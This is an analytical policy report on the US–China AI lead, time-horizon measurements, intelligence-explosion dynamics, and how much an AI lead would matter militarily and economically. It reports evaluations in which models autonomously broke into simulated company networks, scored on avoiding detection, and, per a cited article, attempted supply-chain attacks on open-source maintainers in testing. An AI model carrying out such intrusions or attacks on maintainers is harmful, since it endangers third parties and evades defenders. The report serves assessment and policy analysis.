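| Institute for Progress, in Heffernan | October 2026 | General capability | About 6.5 months |

Publicly available Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones. The gap may be growing, because the United States restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips in November. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, thinks it could reach nine months.

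### DeepSeek in January 2025

DeepSeek, a company owned by a Chinese hedge fund, released its V3 model in December 2024 and its R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI had introduced the first models of this kind four months earlier. DeepSeek made R1 free to download and reported that it beat OpenAI's o1 on several tests.

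The claim about cost caused the greatest alarm. In its technical report on V3, DeepSeek wrote that training had taken 2.788 million hours of chip time, or about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. DeepSeek noted that this covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. The rental price also left out salaries and the cost of buying the chips. Many people nevertheless took $6 million as the whole cost of R1. On 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss by any company in American history, and the investor Marc Andreessen called R1 AI's Sputnik moment.

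Senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said DeepSeek surprised them, according to The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*. They had little excuse, because Chinese newspapers had profiled the company in 2023, the research firm SemiAnalysis had written about it several times, and some Pentagon staff were using its chatbot by the autumn of 2024. DeepSeek had also previewed its reasoning model in November, and its training cost figure had been public for a month before the market fell.

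The Cipher Brief argues that intelligence agencies still give too little attention to economic and technological competition. Their analysts also must clear bureaucratic hurdles before talking to American companies, because the agencies treat such conversations as intelligence collection. The Cipher Brief adds that many leading American developers were surprised too, while Langan Riekhof and Lin found that most researchers were not. Both may be right, since someone who had read the V3 report could have expected a strong reasoning model without expecting it so soon.

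Later measurements made R1 look good but less revolutionary. It scores 139 on Epoch AI's index, between OpenAI's o1-mini from September 2024, at 137, and o1 from December, at 143. R1 had therefore passed a four-month-old model but had not caught up with a month-old one. In September 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, but it helps explain why the shock to the market faded. By the spring of 2026, the gap between DeepSeek's best model and the American ones was wider than when R1 came out.

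A similar alarm followed in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. The model beat the leading American models at front-end coding on Arena, and Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, NIST (2026) published a test in which models try to break into a simulated company network. Kimi K3 succeeded in one attempt out of ten, while the two best American models succeeded in six and seven. Ten attempts are too few to compare the models precisely, but enough to show that the lead had not disappeared.

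### Time horizons and the arithmetic of a lead

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to the model. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to the results to estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which it calls the time horizon. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the researchers, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon was 4 hours and 50 minutes. That figure is how long the tasks take people, not how long the model worked, and it does not mean the model could do everything a person can do in that time.

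In November 2026 METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached as much as 27 hours for public models. The measurement becomes less certain as horizons grow, because few test tasks are long enough. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes a model whose horizon could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. The tasks also have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, unlike much real work.

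A delay in months can be converted into a ratio of time horizons:

ratio = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

If the doubling time falls, the gap between the best American and Chinese models can widen rapidly even though the delay stays the same. With a delay of seven months and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the ratio of their horizons is 2 to the power of 1.94, or about 3.85. If the American model had a horizon of 27 hours, the Chinese model's would be about 7 hours. In 2025 METR estimated the doubling time at about seven months, so the same delay would have meant a ratio of only 2. If the doubling time fell to one month, the ratio would be 128.

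The ratio compares the length of tasks, not power. A state whose models can do tasks 128 times as long does not have 128 times the military strength, or even 128 times as much useful work from its AI. If a cyberattack depends on steps that each take a skilled person two hours, a model with a 7-hour horizon may be nearly as useful as one with a 27-hour horizon. But if the attack depends on a single 20-hour step, the shorter horizon could make it impractical. The lead matters when an important task falls between the two horizons, and nobody has a good list of such tasks.

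The calculation also assumes that both sides progress at the same speed. Suppose China is seven months behind, and American progress then doubles in speed while Chinese progress doesn't. After a year, the Americans have made 24 months of progress at the old pace and the Chinese 12, so the gap is 19 months at the old pace. The Americans covered that distance in 9.5 months, so China's lag in calendar time has grown only from 7 months to 9.5.

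### How an intelligence explosion would work

The delay could grow in this way if AI sped up AI research in one country first. The faster research would produce better AI, which would speed up research further. If this feedback were strong enough, it would become an intelligence explosion.

When AI does research, progress accelerates only if research speeds up faster than it gets harder, as people use up the easier ideas. Suppose each doubling in AI's ability makes research run twice as fast, but the next doubling takes 50 percent more work. Each doubling then takes three-quarters as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the next two take 9 and 6.75, and ten doublings take about 45 months instead of the 120 they would take at a constant pace. Now suppose research runs only 50 percent faster after each doubling, while the work doubles. The first three doublings then take 12,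 16 and 21 months, so progress slows down even though AI is doing more and more of the research. The argument over an intelligence explosion is largely about which of these cases is closer to the truth, and for how long.

Taken literally, the accelerating case gives an infinite number of doublings within 48 months, so something must stop it. One limit is the work that AI cannot yet do. If AI makes 80 percent of a research project ten times as fast and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole project runs only about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would run only five times as fast.

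The number of chips available for experiments is another limit. A company with 100,000 research chips can run 100 experiments at a time if each needs 1,000 chips, whether it has 500 researchers or 500,000 automated ones. Better researchers would choose better experiments and might learn more from small ones, but some ideas can only be judged in a large training run, which can take months. New computing capacity is doubling about every nine months, according to Bogaart and colleagues, and AI cannot build factories as quickly as it writes code.

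Data could also run short. Models now learn much of what they know by practising tasks and being scored, which works best when a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Since much of AI research is programming, a feedback loop could start in AI research while progress in diplomacy or military strategy stayed slower.

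### The evidence from inside the companies

The best evidence so far comes from METR, which examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026, as summarized in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI, but considered that share very uncertain. It saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress during the next 12 months, but had little confidence in this.

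Before the report came out, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent speed-up look larger. Anthropic's employees estimated informally that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR gave this little weight because the employees answered quickly and an individual's speed-up can differ from the company's.

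Progress on the Epoch index has also been fast. The best score rose 20 points in a year, from about 154 in November 2025 to 174. The usual rate since late 2024 had been 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. But Bogaart and colleagues caution that the latest record is a single data point.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* describes a more modest role for AI agents in the company's own laboratories. Between March and October 2026, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI concludes that humans are still central to its research.

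### Forecasts and their critics

In November 2026 several forecasters moved their predicted dates for advanced AI earlier. The AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. Its members put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65 percent chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

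These forecasts concern different milestones, so they agree less closely than they appear to. They are also not independent, because forecasters rely on much of the same evidence, including METR's time horizons and signs that AI is speeding up research at the leading companies. Some forecasters run or advise AI companies. But forecasters have often underestimated the pace of progress as well as overestimated it. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial speed-up at Anthropic.

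Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes the most useful objection, which is that time horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real research and that the gap between forecasts and practice is growing. OpenAI's figures support the first claim. If its agents succeed about half the time on tasks of around three hours, their practical horizon is roughly a ninth of METR's 27 hours. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, likewise describe a test of six models on 11 tasks drawn from Epoch AI's own work, and conclude that AI could not yet automate that work.

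The same figures support Naam's argument about speed less well. OpenAI's agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length of task they could manage at a given success rate had more than doubled in seven months. Naam uses a stricter measure, the task length at which agents succeed 80 percent of the time, and finds that between June and October it grew much more slowly than forecasters had projected. This matters because work that nobody checks needs high reliability, although four months is a short period.

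How quickly horizons grow matters more than their present level. A task that would take a person a working year is about 2,000 hours long. A horizon of 27 hours that doubles every 3.6 months would reach that length in the autumn of 2028, and a three-hour horizon growing at the same rate would reach it about 11 months later. If the three-hour horizon doubled every seven months instead, it would not reach 2,000 hours until 2032. A government planning for AGI should therefore watch how quickly horizons grow on real work, since a ninefold disagreement about their present level changes the date much less.

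### Models that the public has not seen

All published comparisons between China and the United States rely on released models, but companies use their best models internally first. Leaving out unreleased models affects estimates of progress as well as of the gap. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress on the Epoch index was 1.9 times the earlier pace. Anthropic had previously published a figure of 1.7, and METR's was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released.

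An analyst can find the true delay by taking the public delay, adding the time American companies hold back a finished model, and subtracting the time Chinese companies do. Suppose Chinese models come out seven months after comparable American ones. If American companies wait three months to release a model and Chinese companies wait one, the true delay is nine months. If American companies wait two months and Chinese companies wait six, the true delay is three months.

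There is some evidence about how long each side waits to release a finished model. American companies often publish when a model finished training or when staff began using it, and they have had reasons to delay models with strong hacking abilities. Smaller Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have much less reason to wait because, according to the Hindustan Times article, they make no profit and must keep releasing models to raise money. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have other income and are thought to hold large stocks of Nvidia chips, so if China is keeping a powerful model secret, one of these three is more likely to have it.

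If American companies hold models back for one to four months and Chinese companies for up to three, the true gap is between 5 and 11 months. For China to be secretly ahead, a Chinese company would have to hold back a finished model for at least seven months longer than its American rivals do. That is possible, but the government would probably have to pay for the delay. This estimate also leaves out any model that a government never intended to release, since the history of commercial releases is no guide to such models.

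## Judging what an AI lead is worth in war

For most weapons, a lead of 5 to 11 months would hardly matter. Armies keep tanks for decades, so a state gains little by having a new one half a year before its rival. But several influential writers think a lead of a few months in AI could let one state dominate all the others.

### The argument for dominance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the idea well known in *Superintelligence* (2014). A state has a decisive strategic advantage if it is so superior that it could impose its will on all its rivals and keep that position. Bostrom thought that the first project to build superintelligence might gain such an advantage and use it to form a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, describe the version of the argument that is now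 common. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A state or company builds AI far better than the best humans and keeps it under control.
2. The AI takes over AI research, and an intelligence explosion turns a lead of a few months into one that nobody can close.
3. The AI invents new weapons and runs the factories that make them.
4. The weapons can disarm any rival, including a nuclear power, at little cost to the attacker.
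5. The leader uses them, or threatens to, and shuts down every other advanced AI programme.

The conclusion is true only if all five steps hold. Someone who gives each step an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion a 33 percent chance. At 50 percent per step, the chance falls to 3 percent, which would still be worth worrying about.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the boldest case that an AI lead could leave even nuclear powers helpless. Amadori and colleagues quote his view that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive. His main precedent, in *Situational Awareness* (2024), is the Gulf War of 1991. By his account, the American-led coalition was perhaps 20 to 30 years ahead in technology and had about 300 dead, while Iraq had tens of thousands. He reasons that if AI compressed decades of military research into a few years, a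 short lead could have the same effect. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition had already built its superior equipment and trained with it, which is worth much more than a lead in designs.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two possible advantages from a lead in AI. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its rivals while leaving their nuclear deterrents intact, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would also nullify those deterrents. The paper compares the only state with superintelligence to the Spanish conquerors who overwhelmed the Aztecs. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because Hernán Cortés took the Aztec capital with the help of tens of thousands of local allies and a smallpox epidemic.

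RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the US government, uses the term "wonder weapon" for a device that emerges suddenly from advanced AI and gives its first owner a decisive advantage. RAND's Jim Mitre put wonder weapons first among five national security problems when he testified to the US Senate in March 2025. He asked what would follow if someone could summon a million programmers as good as the top 1 percent at the touch of a button. He treated such a weapon as a possibility to plan for, saying only that AGI "might" produce one, as The Washington Times (2025) reported. The term covers devices with little in common, so it's best to judge each one separately.

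### Cyber attack

Hacking has the most evidence behind it, because testers can measure it directly. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks and instructs models to break into them. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, in the spring of 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on one such network, with nobody defending it, in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. AISI had estimated in February that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and both models exceeded that trend.

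AISI then spent five months building a harder network called Zero Energy. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive research, with strong security controls and no deliberate way in. AISI announced on 1 December, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), that two OpenAI models had solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research systems in all 12 attempts. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra was slower but also succeeded in every run it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

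AISI tested the models without the safeguards that public versions have. This is a small caveat for a military assessment, because a government could probably obtain an unrestricted model, though it is a large one for a company worried about criminals. It matters more here that Zero Energy had automatic protection but no human team looking for intruders, and that a mistake in the router's settings gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks unaided.

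Evaluators disagree about how far these abilities extend. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that GPT-6 Astra is the first model to reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking. One way to reach it, as OpenAI defines it, is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, so the two companies clearly use "hardened" differently. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra was barely better than its predecessor at avoiding detection, scoring 52 percent compared with 51. That is a serious weakness in a military tool, since an attacker may need to hide in a network for months before a war begins.

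Governments had been giving warnings since the summer. On 22 June the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, wrote that AI would transform both attack and defence, and that the "timeline is not years, it is months" (*Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement*, NSA, 2026). CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* points out that the agencies cited no secret evidence, but the Zero Energy result five months later suggests they were right about the speed.

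On 30 June the CIA director called the capabilities of the best AI models "akin to digital nuclear weapons" (Ratcliffe, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*, 2026). Around the same time, the US government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to the OECD's *CIA Director Compares Advanced AI to Digital Nuclear Weapons* (2026).

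Comparing cyberweapons to nuclear weapons conveys how seriously officials take the threat, but it misleads about how cyberweapons work. A nuclear warhead will destroy a city however well the city prepares, and its owner can threaten to use it for decades. A cyberweapon usually depends on a flaw that the target may fix at any time. Its owner also can't demonstrate it without helping the target find the flaw, so it's better suited to surprise than to deterrence or blackmail.

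AI models that help an attacker find flaws can also help a defender find them. Suppose a state secretly collects 100 flaws in its rival's systems, and the rival uses its own AI to find and fix 10 percent of the remaining flaws each month. About 28 would remain after one year and eight after two. The attacker can keep looking for new flaws, but it can no longer rely on a stockpile saved for a distant war.

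CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* warns that defenders will not benefit automatically. Each repair has to be installed, and although a web browser can update itself overnight, a power station or a warship may wait months. Many organizations have not dealt with much simpler problems. ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* reports that, among large organizations in the British centre's annual report, 88 percent of incidents began through four familiar routes, including phishing and flaws in public-facing software.

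Past wars give some reason to doubt that hacking alone would defeat a country. Russia attacked the Viasat satellite network about an hour before it invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and cut off thousands of users, but Ukrainian forces kept fighting. Weisiger (2025) observes in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* that Russia had every incentive to use its full cyber arsenal and still never disabled Ukrainian society. AI could make attacks more damaging than those. CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* reports that some services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions were still offline a week after an AI-enabled attack in late 2026, which is a serious disruption but far short of a national collapse.

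An attacker would probably gain most in the first days of a war, when blinding an enemy's radars or disrupting its supply system could help other forces to act. The political scientist James Fearon argues this in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He thinks a state able to disable its rival's military networks while protecting its own could gain a great deal, at least briefly. But if both sides suspect that an enemy is inside their networks, neither can trust a complicated operation to work, which might make both more reluctant to start a war.

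### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

A state that could cut off its rival's electricity would still have to fear the rival's nuclear missiles. To escape retaliation, it would have to destroy the missiles before launch, shoot down those that survived, or prevent the order to fire from reaching them.

Suppose the rival has 100 nuclear weapons in separate places, and an attack has an independent 95 percent chance of destroying each one. On average five survive. The chance that none survives is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 percent.

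| Chance of destroying each weapon | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

To be 90 percent sure that no weapon survives, the attacker therefore needs about a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each one. Sending more missiles helps with some failures. If each missile works 95 percent of the time, two missiles aimed at the same target both fail once in 400 times, and the chance that no weapon survives rises to 78 percent. But if the attacker has the wrong location for even one weapon, extra missiles aimed at it will land in the wrong place too.

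These figures assume that each weapon survives or fails independently of the others, but a single failure could disable all of them. If a cyberattack has a 20 percent chance of disabling the rival's command network, so that no surviving weapon receives an order to fire, the chance of escaping retaliation rises from 0.6 percent to about 20 percent, while the average number of weapons able to retaliate falls only from five to four.

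The attack can also fail because one error is repeated across many targets. If the AI that selects targets mistakes one type of decoy for a real launcher, it will probably make the same mistake everywhere, and dozens of weapons might survive.

### Submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear force to find, and overlooking one could be catastrophic. An American Ohio-class submarine carries up to 20 missiles with several warheads each, enough to destroy dozens of cities.

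Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might help create a "transparent ocean" in which submarines could no longer hide. AI can pick faint signals out of noise and combine reports from many instruments, but a country would still have to deploy those instruments at sea. A sensor that detects submarines within ten kilometres covers about 314 square kilometres, so watching ten million square kilometres of ocean would take at least 32,000 of them. A rival would probably notice such an effort, and could keep its submarines close to home, where its forces could remove the sensors. Fearon reports a colleague's suggestion that if the oceans did become transparent, the United States, Russia and China could move missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

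Missiles on lorries are more exposed, and AI could help more here because satellites and drones already take more pictures than people can examine. But the attacker must keep track of a launcher until a weapon hits it. If a launcher travels at 60 kilometres an hour and the attacker's missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, the launcher could by then be anywhere in an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. If a nuclear warhead destroys any launcher within five kilometres, covering the whole area takes at least 36 warheads. Roads would narrow the search, and an attacker that could watch the launcher continuously and redirect a missile in flight might need only one or two.

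In 1991 coalition aircraft made about 1,500 strikes against Iraq's Scud missile force, and a later US Air Force survey could not confirm the destruction of a single mobile launcher. Sensors have improved enormously since then, and Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that this, along with more accurate weapons, had already made nuclear forces much easier to destroy. Better tracking of mobile launchers is probably the most plausible way for AI to erode second-strike capability. The danger is greatest for a small country such as North Korea, which has few launchers and few roads to hide them on. China has far more territory, as well as submarines and more than 300 new missile silos, so an attacker would have to solve several different problems at once.

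### Missile defence and command networks

Aschenbrenner expects that robot factories could make thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. Far fewer would be enough if each interceptor failed independently of the others. If an interceptor hits half the time, a defender that fires ten at each missile lets only about one in 1,000 through. If each missile also releases nine convincing decoys, the defender needs ten times as many interceptors. But the failures may not be independent, because a new decoy that fools one interceptor may well fool all of them.

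A rival can also avoid missile defences altogether. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that would carry its warhead under the sea, apparently in part because of worries about American missile defence. Fearon adds that a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's country in advance, much as criminals smuggle drugs. This would be desperate and extremely dangerous in peacetime, but a government might do it if it thought its deterrent was about to disappear.

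The best argument against complacency is that partial successes can combine. Suppose a first strike has a 95 percent chance of destroying each of 100 weapons, and defences have a 90 percent chance of stopping each one that survives. Each weapon then has a 0.5 percent chance of getting through, and the chance that none does is about 61 percent, compared with 0.6 percent for the strike alone. The attacker would still face a 39 percent chance of losing at least one city.

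An attack on the command network is attractive because one success could affect every weapon. Fearon responds that governments can isolate these networks from the internet more thoroughly and back them up with codes on paper. Weisiger, too, sees no reliable way for AI to get around such isolation. They may be a little too confident, since the Stuxnet worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, entered an isolated Iranian uranium plant and damaged roughly 1,000 centrifuges. But Stuxnet worked over many months and didn't have to succeed at a particular hour. An attack on a nuclear command network has to work at a chosen moment, against every route by which an order could travel.

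Nuclear states also plan for the loss of communications. Each British missile submarine carries a letter from the prime minister that tells the captain what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Russia's Perimeter system can pass on launch orders if the country's leaders are dead. A network outage would usually be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the rival restored communications.

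### Whether countermeasures can keep up

Fearon complains that people who debate AI weapons often assume AI can do anything physics allows, which makes every defence look hopeless. But if a general chooses a route of attack by tossing a coin in private, no AI can know the choice in advance. Nobody can rehearse a strike against a rival's whole nuclear force, so an AI that gave a 99.9 percent chance of success would be relying on simulations, and a leader who acted on that estimate would be risking the country's cities. Fearon concludes that a state without advanced AI would still have many ways to keep its deterrent.

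Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani reach a similar conclusion in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025), an article in *Foreign Affairs*. They examine the same routes and expect nuclear states to answer improvements in attack with countermeasures such as decoys, additional weapons and better-protected networks. But they warn that a state that fears for its deterrent may build a larger arsenal or prepare to launch sooner, either of which could make an accidental war more likely.

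The counter-reply is that a countermeasure helps only if it arrives in time. A new class of missile submarine takes more than ten years to design and build. If AI let one state do 20 years of military research in two, its rival's planned improvements might arrive long after they were needed. When discussing the protection of conventional missiles, Fearon himself accepts that time lags could matter.

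Even with fast research, an attacker would still need to build thousands of sensors, missiles and interceptors, and probably the factories to make them. Within days or weeks, the rival could send more submarines to sea, scatter its launchers and keep some bombers in the air, but only if it knew it was in danger. The attacker would therefore need to work secretly as well as quickly, which is much easier with software than with a vast new arsenal. So for the next few years, a sudden attack on command networks is a more realistic fear than a perfect missile shield or an ocean in which submarines cannot hide. That judgement would change if AI-run factories began to multiply a country's industrial output within months.

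### Conventional war

Nuclear deterrence protects a state's survival much better than it protects its other interests. North Korea has about 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous. Fearon compares a war between powers without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk, so the side that cares more can win even if its army is weaker.

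AI could still decide a war over something neither side would risk its cities for. Taiwan is the most important possible case. Fearon thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on the island, although American missiles in the region are already vulnerable and existing technology could protect them much better.

RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) is the most systematic study of AI in conventional war. It divides warfare into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralized against decentralized command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. It concludes that American forces should use AI to exploit mass, deception, cyber resilience and "mission command", in which commanders set a goal and leave subordinates to decide how to reach it.

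The advice about mass would require the largest change, because the United States has long relied on small numbers of very expensive weapons. When every drone needs a skilled pilot, the number of pilots limits how many drones an army can fly at once. Software that flies them removes that limit. ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won* describes an example from the study in which, according to a mathematical model from the time of the First World War, 950 cheap drones defeat a force of individually better ones.

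The best-known model of this kind is Frederick Lanchester's square law. It measures a force's strength as the quality of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units, because a larger force does more damage and takes longer to wear down. By this measure, 300 drones would each need to be about 10 times as good as their opponents to match a force of 950. The law assumes that every drone can attack every opposing drone, so it works badly when, for example, a microwave weapon disables many at once.

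If numbers matter this much, an American lead in AI models may be worth less than it appears. China makes most of the world's small commercial drones. Even if its models were slightly worse at flying them, China could still win if it had several times as many drones.

The effect on hiding and finding is harder to predict. AI can search satellite images for a tank, but it can also control decoys that move and transmit like a tank unit. AI might let a general direct thousands of vehicles from one headquarters, but jamming could cut the connection and force the units to act alone. RAND's recommendations suggest that it expects armies to need both deception and local initiative, which is roughly the lesson of the war in Ukraine.

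Weisiger also notes that each side in Ukraine has answered the other's drones with jamming equipment and even nets, so an advantage rarely lasts. Forces there lose equipment so quickly that the rate of resupply limits what clever tactics can achieve. He also doubts that superior judgement would bring easy victories. Germany's plan for France in 1940 succeeded partly because the French and British were slow to recognize it, and a quicker response could have cut off the attacking army. An AI might have picked the same plan as the best available gamble, but the plan would still have been risky.

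These are good reasons to doubt that AI would make conventional battles effortless, but weaker reasons to doubt that it would give an army a large advantage, because an army can win a war without a perfect plan or a weapon the enemy can't counter. Weisiger himself expects the gap to widen between armies that use AI well and those that don't.

### How long armed forces take to adopt AI

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that money and organization largely determine which countries benefit from a military invention. He uses the aircraft carrier as an example. Britain had the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but its navy long treated aircraft mainly as support for battleships. Japan and the United States built their fleets around carriers more successfully and overtook Britain. Most other countries could not afford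 the ships or sustain the years of practice needed to use them well.

Horowitz applied the theory to AI in a 2018 article, *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. He argued that if commercial companies lead AI development, the technology will spread quickly and the first state to use it will gain less. That fits today's market, where anyone can download models only months behind the best. But when most armies can obtain a good model, the difference between them depends even more on whether they can change their training, purchasing and command.

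American experience suggests that trying out AI is much faster than adopting it widely. The Pentagon began Project Maven in April 2017 to analyse drone video with AI, and fielded a first version by the end of that year. The system that grew out of it took until about 2025 to reach more than 20,000 users. Hardware has been even slower to arrive in quantity. In August 2023 the Pentagon promised thousands of cheap autonomous drones within two years under its Replicator programme, but it had only hundreds by the deadline.

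Purchasing alone can take longer than the American lead in AI. Before Ratcliffe became director in January 2025, the CIA took up to 24 months to acquire a new technology, and a security assessment took at least nine more. The process often lasted three years or longer. Ratcliffe now aims to complete most purchases within six months, and says the agency made nearly 400 purchases in half a year. That is a large improvement if it lasts, but a completed purchase does not mean that officers have changed how they work.

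Armies adapt faster when they are fighting for survival. Ukraine had a very small drone industry in 2022 and made about two million drones in 2024. A peacetime army has less reason to hurry and more reason to protect existing jobs and weapons, so Ukraine's pace is probably close to the fastest that others could manage.

Slower adoption can easily cancel a lead in models. Suppose American models are seven months ahead, but American forces take 36 months to put a new capability into service and Chinese forces take 24. China would have the capability in service after 31 months, five months before the United States. If American forces cut their time to 12 months, they would be 19 months ahead.

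The Chinese figure in this example is a guess, because China publishes little about how quickly its forces adopt AI. Those forces work closely with a large manufacturing industry, which should help. But they have not fought a major war since 1979, and repeated purges have removed many senior officers, so there is no good reason to assume they will adapt faster than American forces.

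## Judging what an AI lead is worth in the economy

A state whose armed forces adopt AI slowly could still gain military strength from it if AI makes the whole economy larger. New technology raises what each worker produces, and a richer country has more tax revenue, factories and engineers to put to military use. Each step takes time, so an analyst has to estimate how fast a lead in AI would widen the gap in output between countries, and how much of the extra output would go to the armed forces.

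### Britain's industrial lead

Britain in the 19th century is the best precedent for an AI lead. According to Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*, Britain made 4.3 percent of the world's manufactured goods in 1800 and 19.9 percent in 1860. Over those 60 years, its manufacturing output grew on average nearly 3 percent a year faster than the rest of the world's. Its share reached 22.9 percent in 1880, but by 1900 it had fallen to 18.5 percent and the United States had overtaken it with 23.6 percent.

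Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, estimates that British output per head grew by only 0.48 percent a year between 1700 and 1870, a little more than doubling in 170 years. He argues that Britain pulled ahead mainly because its economy seldom shrank.

Britain's industrial lead gave it much more power over some countries than others. In the First Opium War of 1839–42, it defeated China, whose economy had been about six times as large as Britain's in 1820. Most Chinese output went to feed and clothe a huge population, while Britain had steam warships and better guns. But in the Crimean War of the 1850s, Britain needed French help to force fairly modest terms on Russia. Even at its peak, Britain could not have imposed its will on all the other great powers.

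### What a difference in growth rates is worth

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth vary widely. Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026) describes a study by Francesco Filippucci and colleagues, who project that AI will add 1.3 percentage points a year to American growth. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists estimates of 1.5 points from Goldman Sachs and 2.8 from three academic economists.

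People in the AI industry expect much faster growth. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks AI could push growth to 10–15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner has written of 30 percent or more, and Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, advises people to plan for economies that double. Amodei and Douglas work for a company that gains when investors believe such forecasts, though they also see new models before outsiders do.

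To see how these rates would affect a rivalry, suppose a country and its rival start with economies of the same size, and the rival's grows by 4 percent a year.

| Leader's growth per year | A forecast of about this size | Leader's size after ten years (rival = 1) | Years until the leader is twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3% | Filippucci's 1.3 extra points | 1.1 | 56 |
| 8% | – | 1.5 | 18 |
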